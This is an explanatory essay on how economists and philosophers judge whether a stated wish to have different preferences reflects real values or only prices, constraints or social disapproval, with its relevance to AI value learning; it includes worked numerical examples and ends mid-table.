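# When a stated wish to have different preferences is informative: economists' tests and their use in AI value learning

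## What does it mean to want different preferences?

People have preferences, and they also have wishes about their preferences. Dana, an office worker who spends most evenings on the sofa, says "I wish I liked exercise." She may be making a judgement about how to live, or she might say this because exercise is tiring or the gym is a long bus ride away. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about what such wishes show. The question now also matters to AI researchers who work on value learning, meaning methods by which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. They have to decide whether such a system should take Dana at her word and try to make her keen on exercise.

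What Dana means depends on why she says it, and she may have several reasons at once. If exercise tires her out, she may want its health benefits without the effort, and an easier way to get them would satisfy her. If the trouble is the bus ride to the gym, a gym across the street would end the wish. She may also say it because people approve of saying it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the title *You’re allowed to say “X is the action I would want to take, but I wouldn’t be able to”*, argued that exercise carries positive social signals and smoking negative ones, so people have reason to boast about exercising and to describe smoking as beyond their control. The commenter offered no data, but the motive is familiar enough to take seriously. Finally, Dana may think that an active life is a better life, in which case a closer gym would only partly satisfy her wish.

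### Rankings, prices and constraints

Economists describe a consumer by what she can afford and how she ranks bundles, which are lists of how much of each good she gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for simplicity, they often consider only two goods, the one under study and money, which stands for everything else.

Suppose Dana has $50 a week for leisure and is deciding whether to go to the gym twice a week or not at all. Write (2, 30) for two sessions with $30 left over. At $10 a session she can have (2, 30) or (0, 50). If the price falls to $2, she can have (2, 46) or (0, 50). Her ranking, with the best bundle on the left, is:

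(2, 46) ≻ (0, 50) ≻ (2, 30)

Dana stays at home when a gym session costs $10 and goes when it costs $2, but her ranking is the same at both prices. A ranking of things to have or do, like this one, is a first-order preference. A price is whatever she must give up to satisfy a taste, including money, effort, time and other people's good opinion. A constraint is a limit on what she can do, as distinct from what she wants to do. If the gym closes at six and Dana works until seven, she can't choose either bundle with gym sessions, wherever she ranks them.

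Now take a keener person with the same $50, who ranks the bundles this way:

(2, 46) ≻ (2, 30) ≻ (0, 50)

This person goes to the gym even at $10. Call Dana's ranking R and this keener person's ranking R*. Dana has a meta-preference if she prefers having R* to having R. (Other writers call this a second-order or higher-order preference.) She is now comparing whole rankings instead of bundles. At $2 a session, R and R* lead to the same choice, so lowering the price to $2 would get Dana to exercise but leave her with the ranking she says she would like to lose. That would give her what she wanted if her complaint was about the price, but not if she had a meta-preference.

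"Higher-order wish" is a neutral name for any statement that one would like to have different preferences, before anyone has tested what lies behind it. Such wishes are common. The economics paper *Preference over preferences* has examples of people who wish they preferred exercise to overeating, or enjoyed coffee more than alcohol. It also has parents who wish their child preferred homework to television, but that wish is different because the parents will not have to live with the new taste themselves.

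### Where the idea comes from

Much of the modern discussion starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will separates persons from other creatures, while others had pointed to reason. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Course notes from Pomona College summarize the argument page by page.

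Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor would like to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients, but doesn't want to take it, and so has the desire without the volition. Dana could similarly be curious about what runners enjoy but have no intention of running. In consumer theory the difference mostly disappears, because a consumer chooses the highest-ranked bundle she can get. Wanting the ranking R* then means wanting to act on it, so a meta-preference is closer to Frankfurt's volition than to the doctor's curiosity.

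Frankfurt's argument relies mainly on a comparison of two drug addicts. One takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to want it, and Frankfurt calls him a wanton. The other takes the drug but wants not to want it, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt concludes that a person has freedom of the will when she is free to have the will she wants. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) argued more broadly that people can step back and observe their own mental life, approve or disapprove of what they find, and want to stay as they are or to be different.

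A higher-order wish does not always seem to reflect a person's true self. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024), reverses the example of the unwilling addict. Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she did not, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Like the addict, she wishes to be rid of a first-order attitude, but few people would say that the real Sandra is the one who wants to start. Her wish looks like a response to an incentive, the friends' disapproval. Knobe argues that people tend to locate someone's true self in whichever part of her draws her towards what they themselves consider good. He also describes a student who feels drawn to one university subject but on reflection thinks she should study another, when neither is better. He reports that most people side with the unreflective desire.

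Knobe studies how people judge the true self, which is not quite the same as what a person values, but his warning still applies. Most listeners approve of exercise, and may find Dana's wish sincere for that reason alone. The Pomona notes raise another difficulty for Frankfurt, which is whether it matters if a person's desires at the two levels agree because of her upbringing. The same question applies to how they came to disagree.

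Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, gave the idea a logical form in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). He treated the things a person prefers as propositions, statements that can be true or false, such as "Dana exercises tonight". "Dana prefers exercising to resting" is also a proposition, so Dana can have preferences about it too, such as preferring that it be true rather than false. This requires no new kind of attitude, and the step can repeat, so third-order preferences are also possible.

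Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) introduced rankings of preference rankings into economics while criticising how economists defined preference. Under revealed preference, an observer who sees a person choose x and reject y concludes that she prefers x, and her utility is just a numerical record of such choices. Sen observed that anyone who chooses consistently will therefore seem to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Economists were explaining behaviour by preferences that they had defined by behaviour. Sen thought this approach assumed too little, because there are sources of information about preference other than choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

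One of those considerations is what Sen called commitment. You show commitment if hearing of torture leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it. If hearing of it makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. A single ordering of outcomes cannot distinguish commitment from sympathy, so Sen proposed "rankings of preference rankings" to express moral judgements, which he called metarankings in the abstract of *Rational Fools*. He acknowledged that observed choices alone could not establish how much commitment matters in practice, and that economists would need other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

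The problem with Dana's sentence comes up again in discussion of this idea. The blog essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), which quotes these passages, uses the example "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" and takes it to show a preference for the ranking that puts the vegetarian dish above the lamb. It may well show that, but a person who finds lamb expensive, or whose friends are all vegetarians, could say the same thing. The essay gives a good example of what a meta-preference would look like but doesn't argue that the speaker has one.

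### The advice to look at prices first

Stigler and Becker (1977) gave economists nearly the opposite advice in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, published the same year as *Rational Fools*. They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They took the Latin proverb in their title to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are a lasting fact and the same for everybody, which leaves nothing to argue about. An economist who finds a difference in behaviour should therefore keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes instead of concluding that tastes differ.

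The advice works only if prices include more than what shops charge, so Stigler and Becker widened the notion. In their model, a household uses the goods it buys, together with its time and skills, to produce what it cares about, such as the enjoyment of music. Its utility comes from that enjoyment rather than directly from the goods. Nobody sells the enjoyment, but it has a "shadow price", the cost of producing a little more of it.

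Their main example is the observation that people who hear good music come to want more of it. The usual explanation is that their taste has changed. Stigler and Becker's is that listening builds skill, and skill makes each later hour more productive. For the shadow price of music appreciation at a given age they derive

π = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour of listening produces, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save. As skill accumulates MP goes up, and w / MP comes down. A shrinks as well, since fewer years remain in which to use the skill, and that pushes the price the other way. Stigler and Becker assume that the first effect is the stronger. The price of appreciation then falls with experience, and the listener consumes more of it with the same tastes as before.

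Exercise fits the model rather well. An hour of running gives an unfit person a lot of discomfort and little pleasure, but after six months of practice the same hour gives more pleasure. If Dana runs happily next year, her friends will say that she has come to like it. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are the same and that training has made her better at getting pleasure from running. On their view, a keen runner also has the same tastes as Dana, so she has no different taste to envy. "I wish I liked exercise" then means something like "I wish I had already done the training."

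Beliefs about prices matter as much as the prices themselves. In Stigler and Becker's account, advertising leads a household to believe, correctly or not, that it gets more of what it cares about from a given purchase, so demand rises without a change in taste. Dana may likewise overestimate how unpleasant the gym is.

Stigler and Becker did not claim to have shown that everyone has the same tastes. They said that their thesis cannot be proved directly, that anyone could list behaviour it does not yet explain, and that economists should judge it by whether it gives more useful results than its rival. The thesis seems sound as a rule about where to look first, and it would have led to the right explanation for the bus ride and the expensive cut of lamb. But it is too strong as a rule about what economists may find. An economist who is free to assume unseen costs of skill, effort or prestige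 can redescribe almost any wish as a complaint about prices, and then nothing Dana said could count as a judgement about how to live. The economist needs some evidence for the supposed price other than the wish it is meant to explain.

### When a wish is informative

Sen's proposal and Stigler and Becker's can be put to work together. A listener begins with what she knows of Dana's prices and constraints, and then asks whether the wish adds anything. A higher-order wish is informative if learning of it should change the listener's estimate of what the person values, given what the listener already knows of the person's prices and constraints. Let V be the hypothesis that Dana thinks an active life better, W the fact that she states the wish, and K the listener's knowledge of her prices and constraints. Then W is informative about V when

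Pr(V | W, K) ≠ Pr(V | K)

The left side is the probability of V after hearing the wish, and the right side is the probability before hearing it. They differ when people who hold the view would state the wish at a different rate from people who do not.

Suppose the listener starts with a 30% chance that Dana holds the view, and that 90% of people who hold it would state the wish. If 80% of the others would state it too, because it is a pleasant thing to say, hearing it raises the chance only to about 33%. If just 10% of the others would state it, the chance rises to about 79%. Dana may say the same words with the same sincerity in both cases, but the results differ because fewer people without the view would state the wish in the second.

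So informativeness comes in degrees, and it depends on the listener. Someone who knows nothing about the gym may learn from Dana's wish that it is far away, which is worth knowing but concerns a price. A wish that tells the listener nothing about what Dana values beyond her beliefs about prices, constraints and other people's approval is an uninformative wish. One that still holds once those beliefs are accounted for is a substantive meta-preference. Dana's wish could fall short in any of these ways:

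- She may want the new taste only because it would be cheaper to satisfy than the one she has.
- She may like exercise well enough already, and lack the time or the health for it.
- She may be saying what her colleagues like to hear.
- On another day she might agree just as readily that she wishes she could enjoy an idle evening without guilt.
- She may have no quarrel with her tastes, and want help in keeping to plans that she makes in the morning and drops by the evening.
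- She may be wrong about what exercise would cost her, and lose the wish when she finds out.
- Like Frankfurt's doctor, she may be curious about a desire on which she has no wish to act.

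## Is the wish only for tastes that are cheaper to satisfy?

Some tastes cost more to satisfy than others. A person who loves good wine spends more to enjoy an evening than one who is happy with beer, and may wish for the cheaper taste without thinking it better.

### A shop that sells preferences

The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, published an essay that opens with the question "What preferences do you want?" The author, an economist, admits that the question makes no sense in standard economic theory, which takes preferences as given. But people do try to change their preferences, and the author treats this like choosing what to buy.

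Imagine a shop in a mall that sells preferences, with the ones that are cheap to satisfy at the front. One of them ranks potato chips above fresh homemade bread, and bread above caviar. Another, in the liquor section, ranks wine coolers (sweet, fizzy drinks made with wine) first, California red blends second and French champagne last. A customer who takes this one home will never buy champagne, even if she can afford it, because the cheaper wine coolers satisfy her more.

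The author concludes that people should want to prefer cheap things, and that it is irrational for a poor person to cultivate expensive tastes. The economist Douglass North, one of the author's dissertation advisers, spoke of being able to "afford your preferences". A rich customer might sensibly choose to love fine red wine and to tell one vintage from another. In the essay, whether a rational person would do so depends on her meta-preference for having such a taste, her income and the price of good wine.

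The author drinks boxed wine and can tell red from white only by looking. The author could afford a finer taste but has not acquired one, so contentment with boxed wine doesn't always come from a tight budget. But if a poor wine enthusiast says "I wish I were happy with boxed wine," prices and income could fully explain her wish. She may think that knowing about wine is one of the best things in her life, and wish only that good wine cost less.

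### Wine, beer and the equal-price test

A small model makes the argument exact. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Tom has $100 a month to spend on drink. Wine costs $20 a bottle and beer $5. A wine lover buys only wine, a beer lover buys only beer, and each bottle of the favoured drink gives one unit of satisfaction. Tom may also value being a wine lover for its own sake, much as some people value being able to read music even when they are not playing. The worth of having a taste is then

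W = m / p + v

where m is income, p is the price of the favoured drink, and v is the value Tom places on being a person with that taste. Let v be 6 for wine and 0 for beer.

Tom loves wine. He buys 5 bottles, and his taste is worth 5 + 6 = 11. If he loved beer, he would buy 20 bottles, and that taste would be worth 20. So he says "I wish I liked beer" and means it. But if both drinks cost $10, loving wine would be worth 10 + 6 = 16 and loving beer would be worth 10, so Tom would be glad to be a wine lover.

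The equal-price test is whether the wish would remain if both tastes cost the same to satisfy. Tom's would not. It was also misleading, because his stated wish favoured beer, while his view apart from prices favours wine. A friend who believed him and rid him of his interest in wine would have removed something he valued. A fall in the price of wine from $20 to $7 would have ended the wish without changing that interest.

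Income has a less obvious effect than the essay suggests. If Tom's budget doubles at the original prices, loving wine is worth 16 and loving beer is worth 40, so he has more reason to wish for beer than before. The essay's conclusion about the rich depends on the further assumption that people get less out of extra spending as they grow richer. Suppose nobody enjoys more than 20 bottles a month, and Tom has $400. He can buy all the wine he could enjoy, and loving it is worth 26. Loving beer is worth 20 plus whatever he could do with the $300 he would save. If he is rich enough that $300 is worth less than 6 units to him, he will be content with his expensive taste.

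The shop also makes it easy to forget the cost of acquiring a taste, which Stigler and Becker counted as a price like any other. A beer drinker might be 6 units better off as a wine lover and still not think the change worth a year of tastings. That person can sincerely wish they already had the taste. A fair test therefore excludes both the cost of learning to like wine and the cost of buying it.

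### How much does each bottle please?

So far a wine lover and a beer lover have got the same satisfaction from a bottle. The AIER author doubts whether anyone could know this, and wonders if one person can compare the happiness of life with a cultivated taste and life without it. Let k be the satisfaction that a wine lover gets from each bottle of wine, while a beer lover's bottle still counts as one unit:

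W(wine) = k × m / p + v

If a wine lover enjoys each bottle four times as much, both of Tom's comparisons change:

| Prices | Units per bottle of wine (k) | Worth of loving wine | Worth of loving beer | Tom would rather love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine $20, beer $5 | 1 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 20 | beer |
| Both $10 | 1 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 | wine |
| Wine $20, beer $5 | 4 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 20 | wine |
| Both $10 | 4 | 40 + 6 = 46 | 10 | wine |

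With k at 4, Tom has no reason to wish for beer even when wine costs $20. If v were zero, a beer drinker's wish to love wine would still pass the equal-price test, by 40 to 10. That drinker would see nothing admirable in loving wine but would expect more pleasure from it. Prices don't explain the wish, so it counts as a substantive meta-preference, though it expresses a view only about pleasure, not about what kind of person to be.

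A low k makes the test unreliable in another way, because the result can depend on which equal price is used. If a wine lover gets only half a unit from each bottle and v is again 6, loving wine wins by 5 + 6 = 11 to 10 when both drinks cost $10. When both cost $5, it loses by 10 + 6 = 16 to 20.

The test requires that the two tastes cost the same to satisfy, but equal prices per bottle don't guarantee this. A unit of satisfaction costs a wine lover p / k and a beer lover p. When k is 4 and wine costs $20, a unit costs the wine lover $5, the same as it costs the beer lover. The tastes were therefore equally cheap to satisfy at the original prices, and the difference between 26 and 20 is 6, which is v. So the test isolates the value Tom places on being a wine lover, provided that whoever runs it knows k.

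We can't infer k from Tom's purchases. He buys five bottles when wine costs $20 and ten when it costs $10, whether each bottle gives him one unit or four.

Economists met the same problem when they tried to work out how much more money a family needs than a single person to be equally well off. The ratio of the two incomes is called an equivalence scale, and governments use such scales to set poverty lines. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006), in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, explain why economists cannot work out the traditional scale from spending data. An indifference curve joins the bundles of goods that someone likes equally well. A household and a single person have different preferences, so they share no curve on which to compare them. *The Influence of Household Composition on Household Expenditure Patterns*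 similarly finds that theories that fit the same spending data equally well can imply quite different costs of children.

Browning and colleagues cite a proof by Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel (1991) that spending data can establish changes in an equivalence scale but never its level. The same is true of Tom. Ignoring v, a wine lover needs $400 / k at the original prices to be as satisfied as a beer lover with $100, and $100 / k when both drinks cost $10. An economist could work out from purchases alone that the change in prices divided the required income by four, but not whether it fell from $400 to $100 or from $100 to $25. In the first case, loving wine was the more expensive taste at the original prices, while in the second it wasn't at either set of prices.

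Browning and colleagues get round the problem by comparing the same person, with the same tastes, in two living arrangements. If a couple spends y, and the wife would need y* alone to reach the indifference curve she reaches in the marriage, her "indifference scale" is y* / y. They suggest using it to decide how much life insurance a couple needs. The payment would keep a widow at her old material standard of living, but it would not compensate her for grief or for any change in her preferences after her husband's death. This is a good solution for insurers because it avoids comparing one set of tastes with another, but it cannot help with Tom's wish, which involves that comparison.

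### Conditional and unconditional preferences

Browning and colleagues credit Robert Pollak and Terence Wales with setting out the problem in detail. Their 1979 distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences explains why more data of the same kind would not help. A family's conditional preferences rank bundles of goods given the number of children it has, while its unconditional preferences rank combinations of goods and children. The grocery bills of a couple with three children show how they divide their money given that they have three, but not whether they would rather have two children and the same income. Parents who longed for a third child may be much happier than before, even though there is less for each person.

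Tom's shopping likewise shows how he ranks drinks, given that he loves wine. When he says "I wish I liked beer", he is expressing an unconditional preference, which ranks one combination of taste, income and prices against another. The equal-price test is to ask him for two such rankings, one at the prices he faces and one as if beer and wine cost the same.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve makes much the same distinction for a single person's values in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. In his terms, a person's limited preferences rank situations with her preferences held constant, while her extended preferences rank situations and preferences together. He describes two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent, but only one would gladly give up the taste for fine dining and develop a taste for music instead. An observer could not discover this difference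 by watching them order dinner.

Voorhoeve also describes a way to assign numbers to extended preferences. Paul is a struggling artist. Judged by his present preferences, the best outcome is to be a successful artist with an artist's preferences, which scores 1, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, which scores 0. The score of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome in a lottery between the best and the worst that Paul would accept as an even exchange for it. If he is indifferent between his present life and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome, his present life scores 0.8.

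Tom could answer the same kind of question. Each answer would give the total worth of a taste at one set of prices, and his answers at several sets of prices would show how much of that total depends on prices. If he were consistent, that would be enough to work out both k and v. But he would be answering about living with tastes he has never had, and there is no purchase to check his answers against.

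Paul's case also raises the question of whose judgement should count. With his artist's preferences, he scores a life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3. If he became that banker, he might score the same life at 1. Voorhoeve argues that using the later score neglects Paul's present interest in who he becomes, while continuing to use the earlier one judges the banker by values he no longer holds. Similarly, the equal-price test can show what Tom now thinks of the two tastes, and the 6 units are his present judgement. If he came to love beer, he might decide that caring about vintages is snobbery and put v at zero.

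Voorhoeve considers a person who, like the preference shop's ideal customer, ranks her present and possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them. She would have meta-preferences in the formal sense, but Voorhoeve thinks she would lack the attitudes that commitment to a cause or a relationship requires. An artist who would drop art as soon as banking became easier to succeed at was never committed to art. Choosing preferences this way seems sensible for drinks, but someone who chose friends or political causes this way would end up with undemanding ones.

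### When the price is other people's disapproval

In March 2019, the economist Bryan Caplan gave an example on the website Econlib of a preference that people might wish to lose because others are hostile to it. He was arguing that mental illnesses are extreme preferences, and he wanted to show that people can have a preference without wanting it. He imagined a button that would turn a gay person straight. He bet that most gay people would gladly have pushed it in the intolerant world of 1960, and he thought that many gay teenagers still would, to fit in and avoid conflict, though he cited no survey. He did not take the wish as a sign that anything was wrong with being gay, since in his view being willing to push a hypothetical button does not make a preference a disorder.

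A reader named Alex replied that such a person would rather not be gay "only because of the social context". Alex wrote that the same person would happily stay gay if he moved to an island where being gay was perfectly fine.

Alex's island applies the equal-price test to disapproval instead of money. In 1960, a gay man who lived openly could lose his job and family and risked arrest, while a straight man faced none of this. The island removes that difference, and if Alex is right, gay men there would no longer wish to be straight. Caplan and Alex hardly disagree about the motive, since Caplan also mentions fitting in. But Alex's reply shows why, however many people pushed the button, a listener should not conclude that they thought it better to be straight. Like Tom's wish for beer, the wish could even hide the opposite view, since some who pushed the button might have been proud of who they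 were but afraid of the police.

Caplan also bet that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. Some of them would surely press it even on an island where nobody minded drinking, because drinking would still ruin their health and hurt their children. Disapproval may be part of the reason an alcoholic wants to lose the craving, but it is much less likely to be the whole reason.

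It seems right to count disapproval as a price, because people face it when they satisfy a taste, it varies from place to place while the taste stays the same, and they weigh it against other things they want. Disapproval can also give someone a good reason to change. A man whose friends dislike his cruel jokes may come to see that they are right. The test can still be applied to him. If he would still wish to lose his taste for cruelty among people who shared it, he has accepted his friends' reason, and if the wish would disappear among them, he only wanted to keep his friends.

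Beliefs absorbed from other people are a harder problem. A man who grew up hearing that homosexuality was a sin might arrive on the tolerant island and still want to press the button. His wish would pass the equal-price test, even though the belief behind it came from the same society that penalised homosexuality. Voorhoeve accepts that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's view of his own welfare after his preferences have changed, and the same doubt should extend to a meta-preference formed under threat. So a wish that passes the test may still be a poor guide to what would be good for the person.

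A listener also has to decide which disadvantages of a taste count as part of its price. Suppose Dana wishes she liked exercise, mainly for her health. Her evenings on the sofa do her some harm, so to equalise prices fully she would have to imagine that sitting still was as healthy as running. If her wish then disappeared, we would still have learned that she cares about her health and has no objection to the sofa as such. The test is more useful when the listener removes one disadvantage at a time and notes which removal ends the wish.

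The AIER essay describes a time when its author paid to be honest and got no approval for it. The author bought an air filter worth more than $100, found in the car park that the cashier had not charged for it, and went back to pay. The cashier was furious, said the store wouldn't care, and called the author an idiot. Nobody would have known if the author had driven home, so the author wanted to be honest, not just to look honest to others, although the author suspects that the cashier took it for showing off. The author is less sure what a much poorer person would do if the device cost $10,000, and supposes that most people would keep the windfall if it were large enough. Someone who values a trait for its own sake, as Tom values his palate, may still give it up for enough money.

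### Do markets give people tastes they would rather not have?

The economist David George thinks that second-order preferences are real and that markets serve them badly. In *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) argues that markets fail at shaping tastes by economists' own standard of efficiency, and he traces the effects in gambling, consumer credit and sexual behaviour. His article *Unpreferred Preferences* (2001) attributes the failure to people having no recognised property rights in their own preferences, so that markets too seldom change a person's preferences for the better, as she herself judges it, and too often change them for the worse.

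The argument resembles the usual one about pollution. If nobody owns a river, a factory can dirty it without paying. Similarly, a company that gives Dana a craving for its snacks profits from the craving and owes her nothing, even if she would rather not have the craving. If she wishes she enjoyed walking, few companies can make money by helping her acquire that taste, because she can walk without buying anything from them.

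Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, describes the approach George criticizes. Economists treat people's tastes as information about their welfare and judge policies by how well they satisfy those tastes, a norm Cowen calls preference sovereignty. They define gains from trade relative to fixed ordinal preferences, which rank options without measuring how much more one is preferred to another. With tastes fixed, economists need no equivalent of k, since they never have to compare life with one taste to life with another. For the same reason, this way of measuring gains can't settle George's complaint. It can show that Dana gains from buying the snack once she craves it, but not whether she was better off before the craving.

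George believes that metapreferences can settle whether a change in preferences makes a person better off. Other economists had modelled inner conflict as a struggle between a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one. In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, George (1998) objected that if the later self would be acting rationally, such models give little reason to let the earlier self restrain it. One self gains and the other loses, and nobody can say whether the person is better off. But if a single person ranks her own preferences, a move to one she ranks higher is an "unequivocal change in one's well-being", as George (2014) puts it in *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible*. That is true as long as her ranking stays the same. Voorhoeve's Paul is a counterexample in which the ranking changes. As an artist, he thinks he would be worse off as a banker,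 but once he is a banker, he thinks he is better off.

The wine and beer model also separates two claims in George's argument, that markets fail when they change people's tastes and that they override people's ideals. Suppose an advertiser turns a contented beer lover into a wine lover at the original prices, and this person places no value on being either. The same $100 now buys 5 units of satisfaction instead of 20, so the person wishes for the old taste back, but only because it is cheaper to satisfy. George is right that the market has done harm, since the seller has gained a customer without paying for the 15 lost units. But this harm doesn't depend on anyone's view of which tastes are worth having. Evidence that people regret the tastes they got from advertising would therefore support his claim of market failure, but would not show that markets override people's ideals.

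Two of George's own topics, gambling and buying on credit, could be sorted in this way. A man who wishes he did not enjoy slot machines may be thinking of the money he has lost, and might lose the wish if the machines ran on free tokens. If he would still be ashamed of spending his evenings there, his wish reflects a view about how to live. Someone who wishes she didn't want things she can only buy on credit may object to paying interest, or to caring so much about possessions.

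George says that he relies on introspection. He writes that he noticed himself freely choosing things that at some level he would rather not have chosen, and that he sometimes felt better off with fewer options. He suggested that people may stop thinking about an option they can't see, so removing it can leave a person with the preference she wanted to have. But being spared the effort of refusing could explain the feeling just as well. With no biscuits in the house, nobody has to refuse them, and the taste for biscuits may be as strong as ever. Introspection of this general kind doesn't decide between the two explanations, but purchases couldn't either, so George has good reason to look beyond them. It would be more informative to ask people whether they would still want to lose the taste if refusing a biscuit took no effort and eating one did no harm.

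## Is the wish a complaint about a constraint?

A man who drinks every night says, "I wish I did not want to drink." If he is trying to stop and can't, he faces a constraint, like someone whose gym closes before she leaves work, and his wish is mainly evidence of the obstacle. If he could stop tonight but would rather not, the wish needs another explanation. Bryan Caplan has argued since 2006 that most heavy drinkers could stop and would rather not. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has disputed this on his blogs since 2015. Their argument is about whether mental illnesses are really illnesses, but much of it depends on how much weight to give a drinker's regret as evidence.

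### Illness as a smaller budget

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, uses consumer theory to restate the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's view that psychiatric diagnoses are moral judgements in medical language. Physical illness reduces what a person can do. Someone with 24 hours to divide between walking and resting covers fewer miles per hour when she has flu, and if she is sick enough she collapses after a few miles. Caplan draws this as a budget line that moves inwards. He argues that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences and leave the line where it was. In his account, an alcoholic has a taste for alcohol so strong that he will risk his job and family for it, and a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and likes variety.

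Caplan calls these preferences extreme, meaning that few people share or condone them and that they have large consequences, but they are as consistent as anyone else's. His exceptions include dementia, which reduces what a person can do, and genuine hallucinations, which he also treats as constraints.

For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes what he calls the Gun-to-the-Head Test: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If we can, the person was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. Most alcoholics would put down the glass at gunpoint, whereas a paralysed man still could not walk. When the threat fails, Caplan thinks it highly likely but not certain that the act is impossible, because some people would rather die than give up what they care about most.

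Few people face the gun, so Caplan relies on evidence about milder incentives. He cites a 1995 study by Jan van Ours of opium in the Dutch East Indies to support the claim that demand for hard drugs is quite sensitive to price. He also cites a 1999 article by Stephen Higgins and Nancy Petry on contingency management, which means paying drug users to abstain, and says that a high percentage of heavy users will stop abruptly for a moderate price. He gives no figures for either claim. In some psychiatric hospitals, staff pay patients in tokens that buy snacks or magazines, and Caplan reports that the patients then wash more, make fewer threats and even talk less about their delusions.

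The payments are better evidence than the opium sales. When the price of a drug rises, total sales can fall because occasional users cut back, even if the heaviest users don't. But a heavy user who stops for money has shown that he could stop, at least while the money lasted.

The test is also much stricter than the ordinary idea of a constraint. Anyone planning Dana's week would say that she can't get to the gym before it closes, but she would leave the office at five if she were held at gunpoint, so under the test her working hours are a preference. Only what is strictly impossible counts as a constraint, and most people who say "I can't" are complaining about something short of impossibility.

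### Two ways to discount the drinker's regret

In 2006, Caplan treated the wish as an excuse. He wrote that few alcoholics will admit to putting drink first, and that professing regret is an excellent way to avoid punishment and blame. In terms of the probabilities used earlier for Dana, he was claiming that drinkers who don't value sobriety would state the wish about as often as drinkers who do, in which case a listener would learn very little from it.

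Alexander's October 2015 reply on Slate Star Codex, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, describes a man who attends three Alcoholics Anonymous meetings a week for three years. After a very bad day he gets drunk, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. When he recovers, he goes back to the meetings. He would hardly go through all this just to cover for one night's drinking. Alexander added that about 95% of people who see an outpatient psychiatrist go by their own choice. That figure is weaker evidence, because a man whose wife has threatened to leave him also goes by his own choice, and he may be going to avoid blame.

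Caplan answered in January 2020 that people can make excuses without meaning to deceive anyone. People who don't want to go to a party say "I can't come" without feeling that they have lied, and he thinks heavy drinkers say "I have a disease" in the same way. This is a good reason not to rely on a drinker's sincerity. But it explains what drinkers say better than it explains why someone would attend meetings for three years. A listener could learn more by asking drinkers who live alone and answer to nobody, since they would gain nothing by expressing regret.

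In his March 2019 Econlib post, which also contains the button for gay people in 1960, Caplan discounts the wish differently. He accepts that it is often sincere. People with a gene that makes them dislike cilantro didn't choose the gene. They can eat cilantro but strongly prefer not to, and some would no doubt rather enjoy it. Alcoholics may feel the same about their priorities. But Caplan says almost everyone would like to feel differently in some important way, such as being less lazy or more patient, so the wish cannot show that anyone is sick.

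That may be a fair answer to the question of illness, but it contradicts the earlier answer on what the drinker values. If his regret is an excuse, the wish is uninformative, but if he really would rather have other priorities, he has a meta-preference. A wish also isn't empty just because many people share it, since nearly everyone sincerely wishes to be free of pain.

Some economists model a person as several selves who want different things. In the 2006 article, Caplan also conceded that such a model might fit a moderate drug user who says he "wants to quit", but he denied that it fits the hardened addict whose only wish is to be left alone. Slate Star Codex called this a surrender of 99.9% of the ground, because most people with addictions do want to be rid of them, or at least of the worst parts. The percentage is rhetorical, but the objection is right. An addict with no regrets hasn't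 stated a wish to change, so we can't use his case to interpret the people who have.

### Goals and urges

Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, applies Caplan's incentive test to conditions that everybody accepts as physical illnesses. He once had a form of shingles that causes severe itching with no visible rash, and he scratched constantly. If someone had threatened to shoot him for scratching, he would have sat on his hands. By Caplan's test, shingles had given him a new preference for scratching. Someone with a migraine would go to a loud party to avoid being shot, so the test would also count her staying in a dark room as a preference. Caplan's defence was that flu still counts as an illness because it lowers the weight he can bench press. Alexander replied that nobody who complains of flu is thinking about their bench press.

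Alexander found Caplan's idea of meta-preferences useful, but wanted separate words for the preferences on each side of the conflict. In his terms, a goal is a preference that a person would prefer to have, and an urge is one they would prefer not to have. Goals and urges compete, and whichever is stronger at the moment determines what the person does. He takes this model from research on lampreys, in which parts of the brain produce rival plans and the animal follows the one with the strongest signal. He doesn't claim that the model is literally true of humans.

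His main example is an imaginary alcoholic who wants to stay sober and look after his family. The numbers are the strengths of the two sides:

| What happens | Staying sober | Drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He develops a strong urge to drink | 100 | 200 | drinks |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug that weakens the urge, and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | drinks |
| A therapist helps him picture his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | drinks |
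| He stakes $20,000 on a year of sobriety and reads a book about self-control | 190 | 180 | stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | drinks |

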